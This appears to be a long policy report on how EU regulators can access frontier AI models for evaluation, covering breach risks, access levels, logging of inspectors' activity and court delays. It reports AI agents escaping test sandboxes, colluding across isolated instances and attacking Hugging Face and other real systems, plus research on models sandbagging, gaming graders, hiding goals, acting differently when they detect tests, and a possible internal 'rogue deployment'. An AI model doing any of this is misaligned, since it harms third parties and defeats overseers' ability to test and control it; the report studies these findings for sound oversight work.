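- **Keeping keys.** Good systems destroy encryption keys soon after using them, so that a later thief cannot read old messages. Guaranteed access would require someone to keep a way of reading them.
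- **Complexity.** Every new feature can interact with others in ways that create flaws, and an access feature is hard to test widely because its use is secret.
- **Concentration.** Whoever holds the keys to many systems becomes an attractive target. An attacker who succeeds once can open everything.

The paper also asked which governments would get access, since China could demand from a company whatever the United States had obtained.

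Much of this also applies to AI. A developer that keeps a helpful-only model so that inspectors can return to it must guard that model too. Connecting inspectors to a sandbox complicates its network rules, and a thief who breaches a regulator with accounts at ten developers could steal credentials for all ten. If the European Commission can order employee-level access, other governments may ask for it too.

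But wiretapping has to be available to many police forces at any moment, without the target's knowledge. A model evaluation can last a few weeks, involve a handful of people and use an account that the developer deletes afterwards. The paper's argument therefore applies best to permanent arrangements, such as a continuous feed of logs, and much less to a supervised visit. The paper also objects to giving police the ability to access every user's private messages, whereas an evaluator needs access to a limited number of models.

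### Escapes from AI tests

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 began in an OpenAI test environment that no regulator was using. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the test started on 9 July and measured how well agents could exploit software weaknesses. The agents used a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied software packages to the test machines to reach the open internet, then attacked Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The breach did not affect its customers' models and datasets, apart from material connected with the test.

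Hardwareluxx reports that the agents were looking for the solutions to the test, but METR, which investigated, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

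Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Someone had misconfigured the test environments, leaving them connected to the internet, and the models exploited simple weaknesses such as poor passwords. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

Outside evaluators also leave test environments open to the internet, as Irregular did in the test where an OpenAI model attacked a real website. Irregular specialises in security, so a newly created team at a regulator could probably make the same mistake.

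Developers can cite these incidents as evidence that one small gap in a sandbox can be enough for a breach, and that agents able to find an unknown flaw in a package service might find one in a regulator's software. The incidents also support regulators, because they show that developers cannot always tell whether their own sandboxes are closed. An outsider who checked OpenAI's network rules beforehand might have noticed that the package service was a risk.

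In April 2026 the press reported that outsiders had gained access to a restricted Anthropic model through a contractor. This case is the least certain, but it most resembles the misuse of an access channel, because a contractor's account, much like an inspector's, belongs to someone outside the company who has permission to use something the public may not. If the reports are right, the outsiders did not need the model's weights to use abilities that Anthropic had tried to keep from the public.

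### What the recipient must do to protect the material

Article 78 of the AI Act sets out the main duties of anyone who receives a developer's secrets. Under Article 78(1), the Commission and everyone else who helps to apply the Act must keep information confidential to protect trade secrets and source code, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. Article 78(2), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, adds that authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and must delete the data once they no longer need it. CISA's old chemical files illustrate why the duty to delete matters.

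Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation extends these duties to the independent experts whom the European Commission may appoint. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have security protocols or access to them. The expert must promise to keep the protocols in place and to protect the confidentiality and integrity of what they see. They are also bound by the professional secrecy that applies to EU officials. If an expert fails to protect confidential information adequately, the Commission may end the appointment but does not have to.

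CCIA Europe criticised the draft for ignoring Article 78(2). It objected that the draft only required the Commission to "take into account" whether an expert had security protocols. It wanted the rules to make the Commission verify those protocols and reject experts without them, and to make experts delete everything when their contracts ended. It also proposed a cybersecurity provision for the Commission itself, based on Article 32 of the EU's data protection law, which requires protection in proportion to the risk and regular tests of that protection.

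The final text seems to answer part of this criticism. It applies Article 78(2) to the experts, which obliges them to delete data, and it requires the Commission to assess their protocols as well as take them into account. Read literally, though, it would still let the Commission appoint an expert whose protocols were weak. It also lacks the separate provision for the Commission's own systems. A general cybersecurity law already requires EU institutions, including the Commission, to manage such risks. But the phrase "adequate and effective" is broad enough to cover both the protection suited to a payroll system and the protection suited to a weapon design. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by naming a standard in each access decision, such as one of RAND's five security levels, and letting an outsider check that its systems meet it.

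A regulator can show that it erased one copy of a file, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists, however the deletion terms are drafted. This is another reason to prefer access channels that leave the regulator with no copies.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published the opposite criticism, that Article 78 lets developers use trade secrecy to obstruct regulators. This seems overstated for general-purpose models. Article 78(1) mainly restricts what officials may do with secrets after receiving them, and an access decision can expressly cover source code and weights. A developer could still argue in court that some item was not "strictly necessary", but that would narrow the request rather than let the developer refuse all scrutiny. The blog post's broader suggestion, access under enforceable confidentiality terms, is close to what CCIA Europe wants, even though the two start from opposite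 concerns.

### Why these cases give no rate

The known breaches are not enough to establish how often regulators leak, because nobody publishes how many channels were open and for how long. Thousands of companies have sent confidential files to the SEC, the OCC and the European Medicines Agency for decades. Without that data, a handful of famous breaches could mean that such channels are dangerous or that they are fairly safe.

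The number of breaches is also uncertain, because only those that someone discovered and disclosed are publicly known. The OCC failed to notice its own breach for at least nine months, and a spy who copies files but never uses them may never be detected.

A small number of evaluations without a leak is weak evidence of security. No leak is publicly known from CAISI's first 40 evaluations. If none occurred and each evaluation carried the same chance *p* of a leak, the probability of that record was (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which is still about one in twenty when *p* is 7 percent. The record would therefore rule out a risk well above 7 percent, but not a risk of one leak in 20 or 30 evaluations. Ruling out a risk above 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 evaluations without a leak.

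Anthropic's review is unusual because it gives the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. There were three incidents in somewhat more than 140,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. But most of those runs may have posed no danger, and the rate measures how often a model escaped a developer's own sandbox, so it can't be used to estimate how often someone breaks in through an outsider's account. Anthropic could calculate the rate only because it had kept logs of runs that seemed uneventful at the time, which shows why such logs are useful.

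Developers also suffer breaches that don't involve regulators. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and the New York Times reported the breach more than a year later. Over about a year, a Google engineer copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets. A thief who could already get the weights from the developer gains little from an inspector's account, so the access channel should be judged by the risk it adds. That risk depends on whether the regulator is easier to breach than the developer.

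Past breaches may also be a poor guide to the next few years. According to ABC News, CERT-EU warned in November that the tool it linked to recent attacks would make automated attacks more frequent and more successful. That would increase the risk to both regulators and developers, perhaps more for whichever is slower to repair its systems.

### What reports would settle it

Existing duties to report breaches do not produce the missing figures. EU institutions must report significant incidents to CERT-EU within 24 hours. American agencies must tell Congress about major ones, meaning those likely to harm interests such as national security, the economy or public confidence. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights. But the Implementing Regulation does not require the Commission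 to tell a developer if someone steals the developer's material from the Commission. The developer should be the first to know, because it may have to change passwords, fix a safeguard or withdraw a model.

To measure the risk, regulators, developers and private evaluators would have to report every evaluation to one body, including those in which nothing happened. For each one, the report would need to give:

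- the type of access, who held the material and how many people and accounts could reach it;
- how long the channel stayed open;
- any breach or near miss, with the dates on which it began, someone noticed it and the other side learned of it;
- whether the intruder used the channel to get in, found it after getting in another way, or never touched it;
- what the intruder copied or changed, and whether the developer's own defences had failed as well.

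Near misses matter because they are more common than thefts. An attempt to log in to an account the developer has closed does no damage, but a hundred such attempts would show that someone wanted access.

The body would also have to keep the details secret, or its database would become a list of weaknesses. Aviation has a partial model in NASA's reporting system, which since 1976 has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others and removed their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally does not punish people for unintentional mistakes they report. But NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent. A similar system for AI evaluators could keep reports confidential, but reporting would have to be compulsory.

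Even then, 300 evaluations might take years, but two experiments could give earlier answers. A regulator could place worthless files that look like model weights or attack logs on its evaluation system and set an alarm to go off when anyone opens them, which would indicate how often intruders get that far. It could also hire testers to attack an access channel before the real evaluation begins and record how many succeed. Their success rate would let the regulator compare a data room, a remote connection and an enclave without risking a real model. It would not show how many real thieves will try.

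## How much access a sound evaluation needs

Developers and regulators also disagree about how much access evaluators need. Deeper access adds risk without improving the evaluation if an evaluator with an ordinary account can already find every danger that matters. But if that evaluator misses serious dangers, relying on the ordinary account because it is safer gives false reassurance.

"Full access" can mean several things that an evaluator could have separately: the model's reasoning text, its internal activity, its weights, a version without safeguards, and the documents and staff that explain how the company trained and tested the model. An evaluator can either use the weights on the developer's machines or receive a copy.

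### What each access level adds

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, each building on the one before. At AL1, evaluators query the model through an API, read its chain of thought and can switch off the classifiers. They also get a helpful-only version and versions saved during training. The developer tells them which dangerous topics the training data covered and whether its own tests gave conflicting results. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.

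AL2 adds log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its next word, the classifiers' responses, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. The developer also describes its own test methods in detail. Charnock and colleagues recommend AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors, and they think developers could provide it today.

Log-probabilities can save an evaluator a great deal of work. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who sees only outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, because (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An evaluator with log-probabilities can feed the answer into the model and calculate its probability in one run by adding up the log-probabilities of its words. This works only for an answer the evaluator can write out beforehand.

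AL3 adds access to activations and gradients, training towards a goal the evaluator defines, and direct access to the classifiers. The developer also provides full reports of its internal tests and a detailed breakdown of the training data. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level when there is a step change in capabilities. When they wrote, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits came mostly from models whose weights anyone can download.

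All three levels assume at least 20 business days, far more than many evaluators get. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they have rarely had access to a model more than a few weeks before its launch. Deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, since log-probabilities reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. Extra documents help less because evaluators don't have time to read them.

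### What the Code of Practice offers evaluators

Charnock and colleagues tie their three levels of access to standards in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The Code does not rank kinds of access, and they acknowledge that others may interpret it differently than they do.

Appendix 3.4 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* grants evaluation teams "adequate" access, including, where appropriate, access to activations, gradients, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code's ordinary list therefore includes the tools that Charnock and colleagues put in their most experimental level, although a developer can argue that a particular evaluation doesn't need them.

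Appendix 3.5 extends the same terms to independent outside evaluators. A developer must involve them unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed as safe, or an early search finds nobody qualified. The evaluators need suitable security protocols and must agree to protect confidential information.

Measure 3.5 requires developers of models already on sale to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can provide this access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Neither Measure 3.5 nor the appendices require a developer to send an evaluator a private copy of the model.

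The Code also requires developers to consider the security risks of deeper access and take precautions. For unreleased models, they must keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and protect the interfaces, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. These rules suit fairly well the case where deep access happens on the developer's own machines.

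### What METR gained after o3

METR's 2025 evaluation of o3 is the best-known example of shallow access. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed, and it complained of missing information. Uuk cites the evaluation to support access to weights and infrastructure, but he also argues that METR would have needed the model's internal reasoning to detect underperformance. An evaluator can get both that reasoning and the missing information without access to the weights, and METR's later evaluations show how much they help.

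In summer 2025, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and it revealed many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

METR also read the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released in November 2025. From tests on 170 tasks, METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. The estimate would have risen to 3 hours and 50 minutes if METR had counted cheating runs as successes, and an evaluator who received only the scores could not have corrected for this.

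METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in the model's reasoning, but called this evidence weak. Reasoning text is informative only if training has not taught the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of it. OpenAI assured METR that it had put no direct pressure on the model to hide such thoughts. METR relied on this and several other assurances without verifying them. An evaluator would need training records and candid staff to check them, but not a copy of the weights.

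METR had more access in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also explained how they used and monitored AI agents. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think they could have made one highly robust. METR could not have reached these conclusions through a customer's account, because customers cannot use the internal models or see how a company monitors its agents.

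Until a company approved the release of its information, it could have left the project without public notice. METR admits that wanting to keep good relations influenced which redactions it contested.

### Models that notice a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, also makes shallow access less reliable. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The experiment needed only black-box access, but it did not show whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

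In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of Apollo and OpenAI, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) trained o3 to consider rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction, before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

The model's reasoning often included statements that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen this belief and more common when they weakened it. Someone who saw only the model's actions would have found a thirtyfold improvement and had little reason to doubt it. To test the effect of this belief, the researchers needed to read and edit the raw reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers.

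Apollo had a similar doubt about Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note. The model rarely deceived anyone in tests, but this might have been because it recognised that it was being tested. Apollo could not resolve the question in the time it had. Anthropic's researchers could investigate further because they had access to the model's internals. They identified patterns of activity associated with recognising a test and suppressed them while the model ran. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, according to the safety report Anthropic published with it. This experiment required white-box access, including the ability to change the model's internal state.

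Reading a model's reasoning can show that it has recognised a test without showing how it would behave outside one. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after a few days of early testing. The model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo expected to learn little about its real behaviour without substantial further experiments. At RUSI's meeting in May, participants concluded that access once considered sufficient was no longer adequate for the most advanced models.

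### Hidden abilities and hidden goals

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts miss. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested 65 versions of an open model, nearly all of which researchers had altered to remove dangerous biological knowledge. Five of their attacks changed only the input, and six changed the model itself. They could undo even the best removal methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. A developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface, so this result supports AL2 but does not show that evaluators need a copy of the weights.

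Deeper access does not always help. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Methods that relied on outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined the models' internals looked more promising but were also unreliable.

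Fine-tuning with a single correct demonstration consistently restored the hidden abilities. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it could not reliably show which models had been hiding abilities. A regulator that only wants to know what a model can do may not need to make that distinction.

Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) compared shallow and deep access most directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers and to conceal this aim. Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth had only an API and failed. But a single team with API-only access is a small sample. The successful teams also searched both the training data and the model's internals, so the experiment could not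 show which they needed.

### BSA's case against weight access

BSA wanted the Commission to remove all references to third-party access to weights from its regulation. It argued that weights let an evaluator fine-tune and repurpose a model, which goes far beyond what an assessment requires. It also argued that compulsory access would conflict with the strict control over weights that regulators expect of developers, and would set a precedent for states with weaker security, weaker rule of law or hostile aims. BSA thought the AI Office could achieve all its objectives through controlled API access, joint testing or a secure environment in the developer's custody.

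These are good arguments against sending the Commission a copy. None of the findings about closed models described above required outsiders to take the weights away. A copy on a government computer would also be outside the developer's control, even if the developer listed it in its register. A hostile state could cite the European order to demand its own copy. It could demand one without that precedent, but a developer that had already complied in Europe would find it harder to refuse on principle.

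The arguments are much weaker against running tools on the weights where they are stored. Fine-tuning is a recognised way to find hidden abilities, and the Code mentions it. Regulators also do not seem to consider internal access incompatible with the developer's custody of the weights, since the Code lists activations and gradients among what evaluators may need. If another country cited the European precedent, the developer could offer it the same supervised arrangement.

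BSA pointed out that Measure 3.5 of the Code lets developers use an API, their own premises or secure hardware, but that measure concerns models already on sale. BSA did not mention the longer list in Appendix 3.4, which covers full risk assessments, including those before release.

BSA also wanted to let evaluators inspect the state of a system but not modify it. This would have ruled out experiments like Anthropic's, which had to change the model's activations during a run. BSA feared that officials might alter a live model, but the developer could prevent this by running the experiment on a separate copy on its own machines. The European Commission kept both "modify" and "model weights" in the final text.

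A regulator might still have reason to want its own copy of the model if it suspected the developer of interfering with the tests or if the tests were secret. A government could hardly put classified questions about nuclear weapons on a company's ordinary servers. An enclave could deal with both problems if it could run a full-size model.

### The least access for each question

The table shows the least access that seems sufficient to answer common evaluation questions. These are judgements based on the evidence above.

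| Question | Least access | How well the evidence supports this |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model on sale give dangerous help? | An ordinary API account | Well, though testers can miss rare failures |
| What can the model do without its safeguards? | A helpful-only version through an API, with tools | Well, unless the model hides abilities; then add fine-tuning |
| Can an attacker get past the safeguards? | An API, the classifiers' responses and a description of the safeguards | Fairly well |
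| Did the model underperform on purpose? | Reasoning text, fine-tuning and training records | Open |
| Does it behave well only because it recognises the test? | Reasoning text, and perhaps the ability to read and change activations | Open |
| Does it have a hidden goal or trigger? | Training data, and perhaps activations and gradients | Open |
| Could an agent escape the sandbox? | Network settings, logs and engineers; no access to the model | Fairly well |
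| Would the company notice its own agents misbehaving? | Internal documents, staff and a supervised test of the monitoring system | Fairly well |

A larger version of the experiment by Marks and colleagues could settle the open rows. A developer would prepare several versions of a closed frontier model: one that underperforms on purpose, one that behaves well only when it recognises a test, one with a hidden trigger, and several with no planted fault. Outside teams would not know which version they had.

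The organisers would assign access at random. Some teams would see only the model's outputs. Other groups would each get one additional kind of access, which would be the reasoning text, the ability to fine-tune the model, the training data or the model's internals, so that the organisers could measure how much each one helped. Every team would work on the developer's machines for the same 20 business days, and the organisers would count both correct findings and false alarms. With 15 to 20 audits for each kind of access, they could usually detect a difference as large as a 25% success rate versus 75%.

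Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, so a perfect score would not prove that a method finds accidental ones. But if teams with access to the model's internals did no better than teams with only reasoning text, fine-tuning access and training data, developers would have a strong argument for refusing white-box access.

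## Whether the developer may log what the regulator does

The developer's computers normally log what an evaluator does, whatever kind of access the evaluator has. These logs help a security team detect theft, but the developer can also use them to see how the regulator tests its model. Article 2(3) of the Implementing Regulation therefore lets the Commission require a developer to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

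The March 2026 draft already contained that limit, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The final text dropped the word "remove", which could have meant uninstalling the software or even deleting records it had already made. A developer can switch a disabled system back on, but the European Commission's final text does not specify when, or who should keep a record in the meantime.

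### Spoiled tests and blind guards

The Future of Life Institute supported this power. Uuk argued that a developer could monitor the Commission's tests and adapt the model's behaviour, and called the measure proportionate. The developer could do this without retraining the model. If it read the prompts from the first two days, it could tighten its classifiers on those subjects overnight, and for the rest of the evaluation the Commission would be testing a better-defended model than the one customers had been using.

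The American arm of the accounting firm KPMG used advance knowledge in this way. Between 2015 and 2017, it obtained confidential lists of the audits its regulator planned to inspect, and its staff reviewed those audits and improved the paperwork before the inspectors saw it. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams. The lists came from people at the regulator, not from logs, but an AI developer that could read the Commission's prompts would face a similar temptation.

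BSA wanted the Commission to delete the power. It argued that without logs, a developer cannot verify that someone with access to its source code, weights or live systems used them only for the stated evaluation. It also argued that Article 92 of the AI Act provides no basis for the power. The Commission could reply that Article 92 requires it to set the detailed arrangements for evaluations, although "arrangements" would have to be read broadly to include this power.

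CCIA Europe said that disabling logs would conflict with Article 55(1)(d) of the Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It said this could also break rules enforced by data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies or financial regulators.

An order that conflicts with other regulators' rules is a harder problem for a developer than one that conflicts with Article 55(1)(d). The Commission enforces Article 55(1)(d) itself and is unlikely to fine a company for obeying a Commission order, but it can't promise that a national data protection authority will be as lenient. Article 55(1)(d) could still limit what the Commission may order, because a court would probably not accept that an order was "necessary" if it left a dangerous model without adequate protection.

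An order to disable logs also gives the tests limited protection. The developer's servers have to process every prompt, so a developer willing to cheat could copy the prompts elsewhere, and the Commission would probably not find out. An honest developer would obey the order, leaving its security team unable to monitor the account. Running the tests in a secure enclave would protect them from a dishonest developer better than an order to stop logging.

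### Not all logs reveal the tests

A security log is a list of events that a computer records automatically. A typical entry gives the time, the account, the device, the action and the amount of data that moved. Software compares new entries with the account's usual pattern and raises an alarm if something looks unusual. After a theft, investigators use the entries to work out how the thief got in and what they took.

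Both sides argued about "logging" as a whole, but the records differ greatly in what they would tell a developer:

| Record | Use against a thief | What it reveals about the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Connections: account, time, device and network address | Shows a login from a strange place or at a strange hour | Little, mainly when the evaluators work |
| Data volume in each direction | Shows copying on a large scale | Little, perhaps whether the tests are long or short |
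| Files and model versions opened | Shows what the thief could have read | Some, since the choice of files suggests a subject |
| Commands and changes to the model | Shows tampering | Much of the evaluators' method |
| Prompts and outputs | Shows which dangerous answers the thief obtained | Almost everything |

Records of connections and data volume are enough to detect many thefts. They can miss a small one, such as a one-megabyte report copied during office hours, so a log of opened files is useful too. Logs of prompts and outputs are mostly useful after a theft, when the developer needs to know whether the thief got a working exploit or only refusals.

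Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The promise does not cover connection records, so a developer can keep those and still comply.

Anthropic has said that external evaluators use its API with settings that prevent the storage of content, and OpenAI offered the same on request before a model's release, if technically feasible. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they neither log nor retain evaluators' inputs and outputs, although Google's evaluators share some of these by agreement. These are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest that developers can do without the most revealing logs.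 Developers that give private evaluators this protection would find it hard to insist on keeping the Commission's prompts.

### An account stolen on day 3

Suppose the Commission evaluates a model for 20 days. One inspector's account can query a helpful-only version, read records of old hacking tests and open the weight files. The developer limits the connection to 10 megabits per second. On the evening of day 3, someone steals the inspector's login details and connects from another computer.

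The thief first copies three gigabytes of test records in 40 minutes, then starts on a terabyte of weights. At that speed, copying the weights takes a little over nine days, so the thief could have all of them by about day 13, a week before the evaluation ends.

With full logging, the developer's software can detect within minutes that an unfamiliar computer is using the account and sending out far more data than the inspector ever did. If the security team suspends the account after two hours, the thief will have copied the test records and about 0.6 percent of the weights. The log lists the stolen records, so the developer knows which flaws to fix first and can tell the Commission the same night.

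Some teams would take longer to notice. In March 2026, attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts, and its security staff received the first alerts five days later. With the same delay, the developer would notice the theft on day 8, when the thief would have more than half the weights. Full logging also lets the developer read every prompt the inspectors send, even if no theft occurs.

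**With no logging,** the developer has no record of the thief's connection. Article 2(3) does not stop the Commission from logging its own computers, but those logs would not show the thief, who connects directly to the developer without using the Commission's network. The inspector might notice something odd, such as a session they did not start. Otherwise the thief finishes on day 13 and the account closes on day 20 as planned. The first sign of trouble may come months later, when someone offers the test records for sale.

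By then nobody can establish what was taken or when. The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a theft of weights, but according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that period starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. The report must give the start and end dates and the chain of events, as far as the developer knows them, but in this case the developer could do little more than guess.

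The lack of records could hurt the Commission too. In the July 2026 case about a leaked anti-fraud report, the Court of Justice held that remaining doubt about the source of the leak counted against the Commission. If the courts applied that rule to a leaked model, the Commission would have a strong interest in a log showing that the thief had not used its access.

**With logs held by a third party,** a neutral custodian receives the connection and volume records as they are made, and an encrypted copy of everything else. It alerts both sides on the evening of day 3. The custodian needs the authority to suspend the account on its own, because the thief could finish copying the test records before anyone reaches an official in Brussels at night. It then opens only the sessions that began after the theft, so the developer learns what the thief read and asked but sees none of the inspectors'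 own tests.

A custodian would probably be somewhat slower than the developer's own team, which knows its network better. It might mistake an inspector working from a hotel for a thief unless the inspectors told it their plans. It would also have to pay people to watch the alarms at night. And it would be one more organisation that attackers could target, which is a good reason not to let it hold the decryption key alone.

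### How to keep logs without reading them

BSA proposed that the developer and the Commission agree on a logging protocol to protect both the secrecy of the tests and the developer's security. CCIA Europe suggested confidentiality commitments and controlled evaluation environments that preserve logging. Neither described the details, which would have to include who holds each type of record, who receives the alarms and when anyone may read the contents. The protocol would also need default terms in case the two sides can't agree, or a developer could delay the evaluation by negotiating.

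The sensitive records can be kept in encrypted form so that neither side can read them alone. The logging system encrypts each entry with a public key, and reading it requires the matching private key, which the parties divide into three shares. In one method, the private key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and the developer, the Commission and the custodian each receive a different point on the line. Any two of them can combine their points to work out the line and therefore the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible key.

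The developer and the Commission could then open the log if both agreed. If an alarm went off and one of them refused or could not be reached, the other could open it together with the custodian. To open only the thief's sessions, they would need a separate key for each session. The developer's server is again the weak point, because it handles the prompts before encrypting them.

The parties also need to know that nobody has edited the log. A common method is to link the entries in a chain. For each new entry *eᵢ*, the computer calculates a hash from that entry and the previous hash, *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*). Changing an entry would therefore change its hash and every later one. If the developer sends the Commission the latest hash each evening, the developer can't alter earlier entries unnoticed. The method would reveal a later deletion, but it wouldn't show that the system had failed to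 record an event.

Delayed disclosure would give the developer the full log after the evaluation, so that it could check whether the inspectors had kept to their stated purpose. The date would be hard to choose, because the Commission would want to wait until it had stopped using the questions recorded in the log, perhaps for years. A custodian could check the inspectors' conduct sooner and tell the developer only whether it had found anything improper.

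### Watching the watchers in finance

The closest arrangement in finance involves SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury ordered it to hand over payment data for terrorism investigations. SWIFT negotiated the right to have its representatives watch the Treasury's searches and stop any that had no link to terrorism.

A 2010 agreement between the EU and the United States requires American officials to log every search of the private data it covers, along with the reason for the search. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can review searches as they happen or later, ask for a better justification and block them. So the EU has already insisted that outsiders should be able to watch what a government does with sensitive private data.

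But watching the searches gave SWIFT no chance to cheat, because the Treasury was looking for terrorists, not testing SWIFT. An AI developer is being tested, so the independent overseers are a better model for AI evaluations than SWIFT's own representatives.

An outside custodian's access to records may be a security risk. In 1997 the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed American stockbrokers to keep records electronically if nobody could alter or erase the files. They also had to appoint an outside party that could retrieve the records for regulators if the firm failed to. Brokers complained that this party's access was a security risk. In 2022 the agency relaxed both rules. Firms may now use a system that records every change, and a senior executive may take the outside party's place.

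### What Article 2(3) allows

The European Commission could adopt any of these designs without changing the law. Article 2(3) allows it to disable logging only as far as necessary, so it can order a developer to stop recording prompts and outputs but keep the connection records. It could require encryption, daily hashes or a custodian as a condition of the access decision under Article 2(1). The confidentiality duties in Article 78 of the AI Act would probably bind the custodian too.

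But nothing in the text requires any of this. The Commission could order a developer to disable every log of the Commission's access if it considered this necessary, and it would not have to keep a substitute record or show the developer one afterwards. A developer that challenged such an order in court would have a good argument, because the Commission would struggle to explain how a list of login times could spoil a test.

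If the Commission later proposed a fine, the developer would receive the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. These might include the prompts that produced the worst answers. The Commission could withhold the rest of the evaluators' records, because the developer's right to see the file does not cover the Commission's internal documents.

The Commission has not explained how it would use the power. After OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a cybersecurity model, a journalist asked what safeguards the Commission was preparing. Its spokesperson said only that it would take the necessary precautions, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The first access decision could list which records the developer must stop keeping, who will monitor the rest, and the date normal logging resumes.

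## What delay costs and what a leak costs

Giving the regulator access before a review risks a leak that the reviewer might have prevented, but reviewing first makes the regulator wait. The choice depends on how long a review takes, how much harm each day of waiting does and how much a reviewer would reduce the risk of a leak.

### How long courts take

In 2025 the EU's General Court took an average of 32.5 months to reach a judgment in competition cases (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court*, 2026). Judgments in "other direct actions", the category that would probably include a challenge to an AI access decision, took 23.4 months. Appeals to the Court of Justice took another 15.1 months on average (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judicial statistics 2025*, 2026). A developer that lost and appealed could therefore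 wait more than three years for a final answer. The General Court seldom agrees to a faster procedure, having granted 11 requests and refused 85 between 2021 and 2025.

Under the EU's access-first procedure, slow courts hurt the developer, because it is the side that has to wait for a ruling. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) warns that a company may win its case too late for the victory to matter, because the damage has already been done.

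Interim relief is quicker, but the court rarely grants it. Of the 39 applications that ended in 2025, one succeeded, in a dispute over a public contract. The court dismissed 28, including the only one about digital regulation, and the other ten ended without a ruling. No developer is known to have asked for protection against the theft of a model, so these figures are a poor guide to how a judge would treat a well-supported warning that a model could be stolen.

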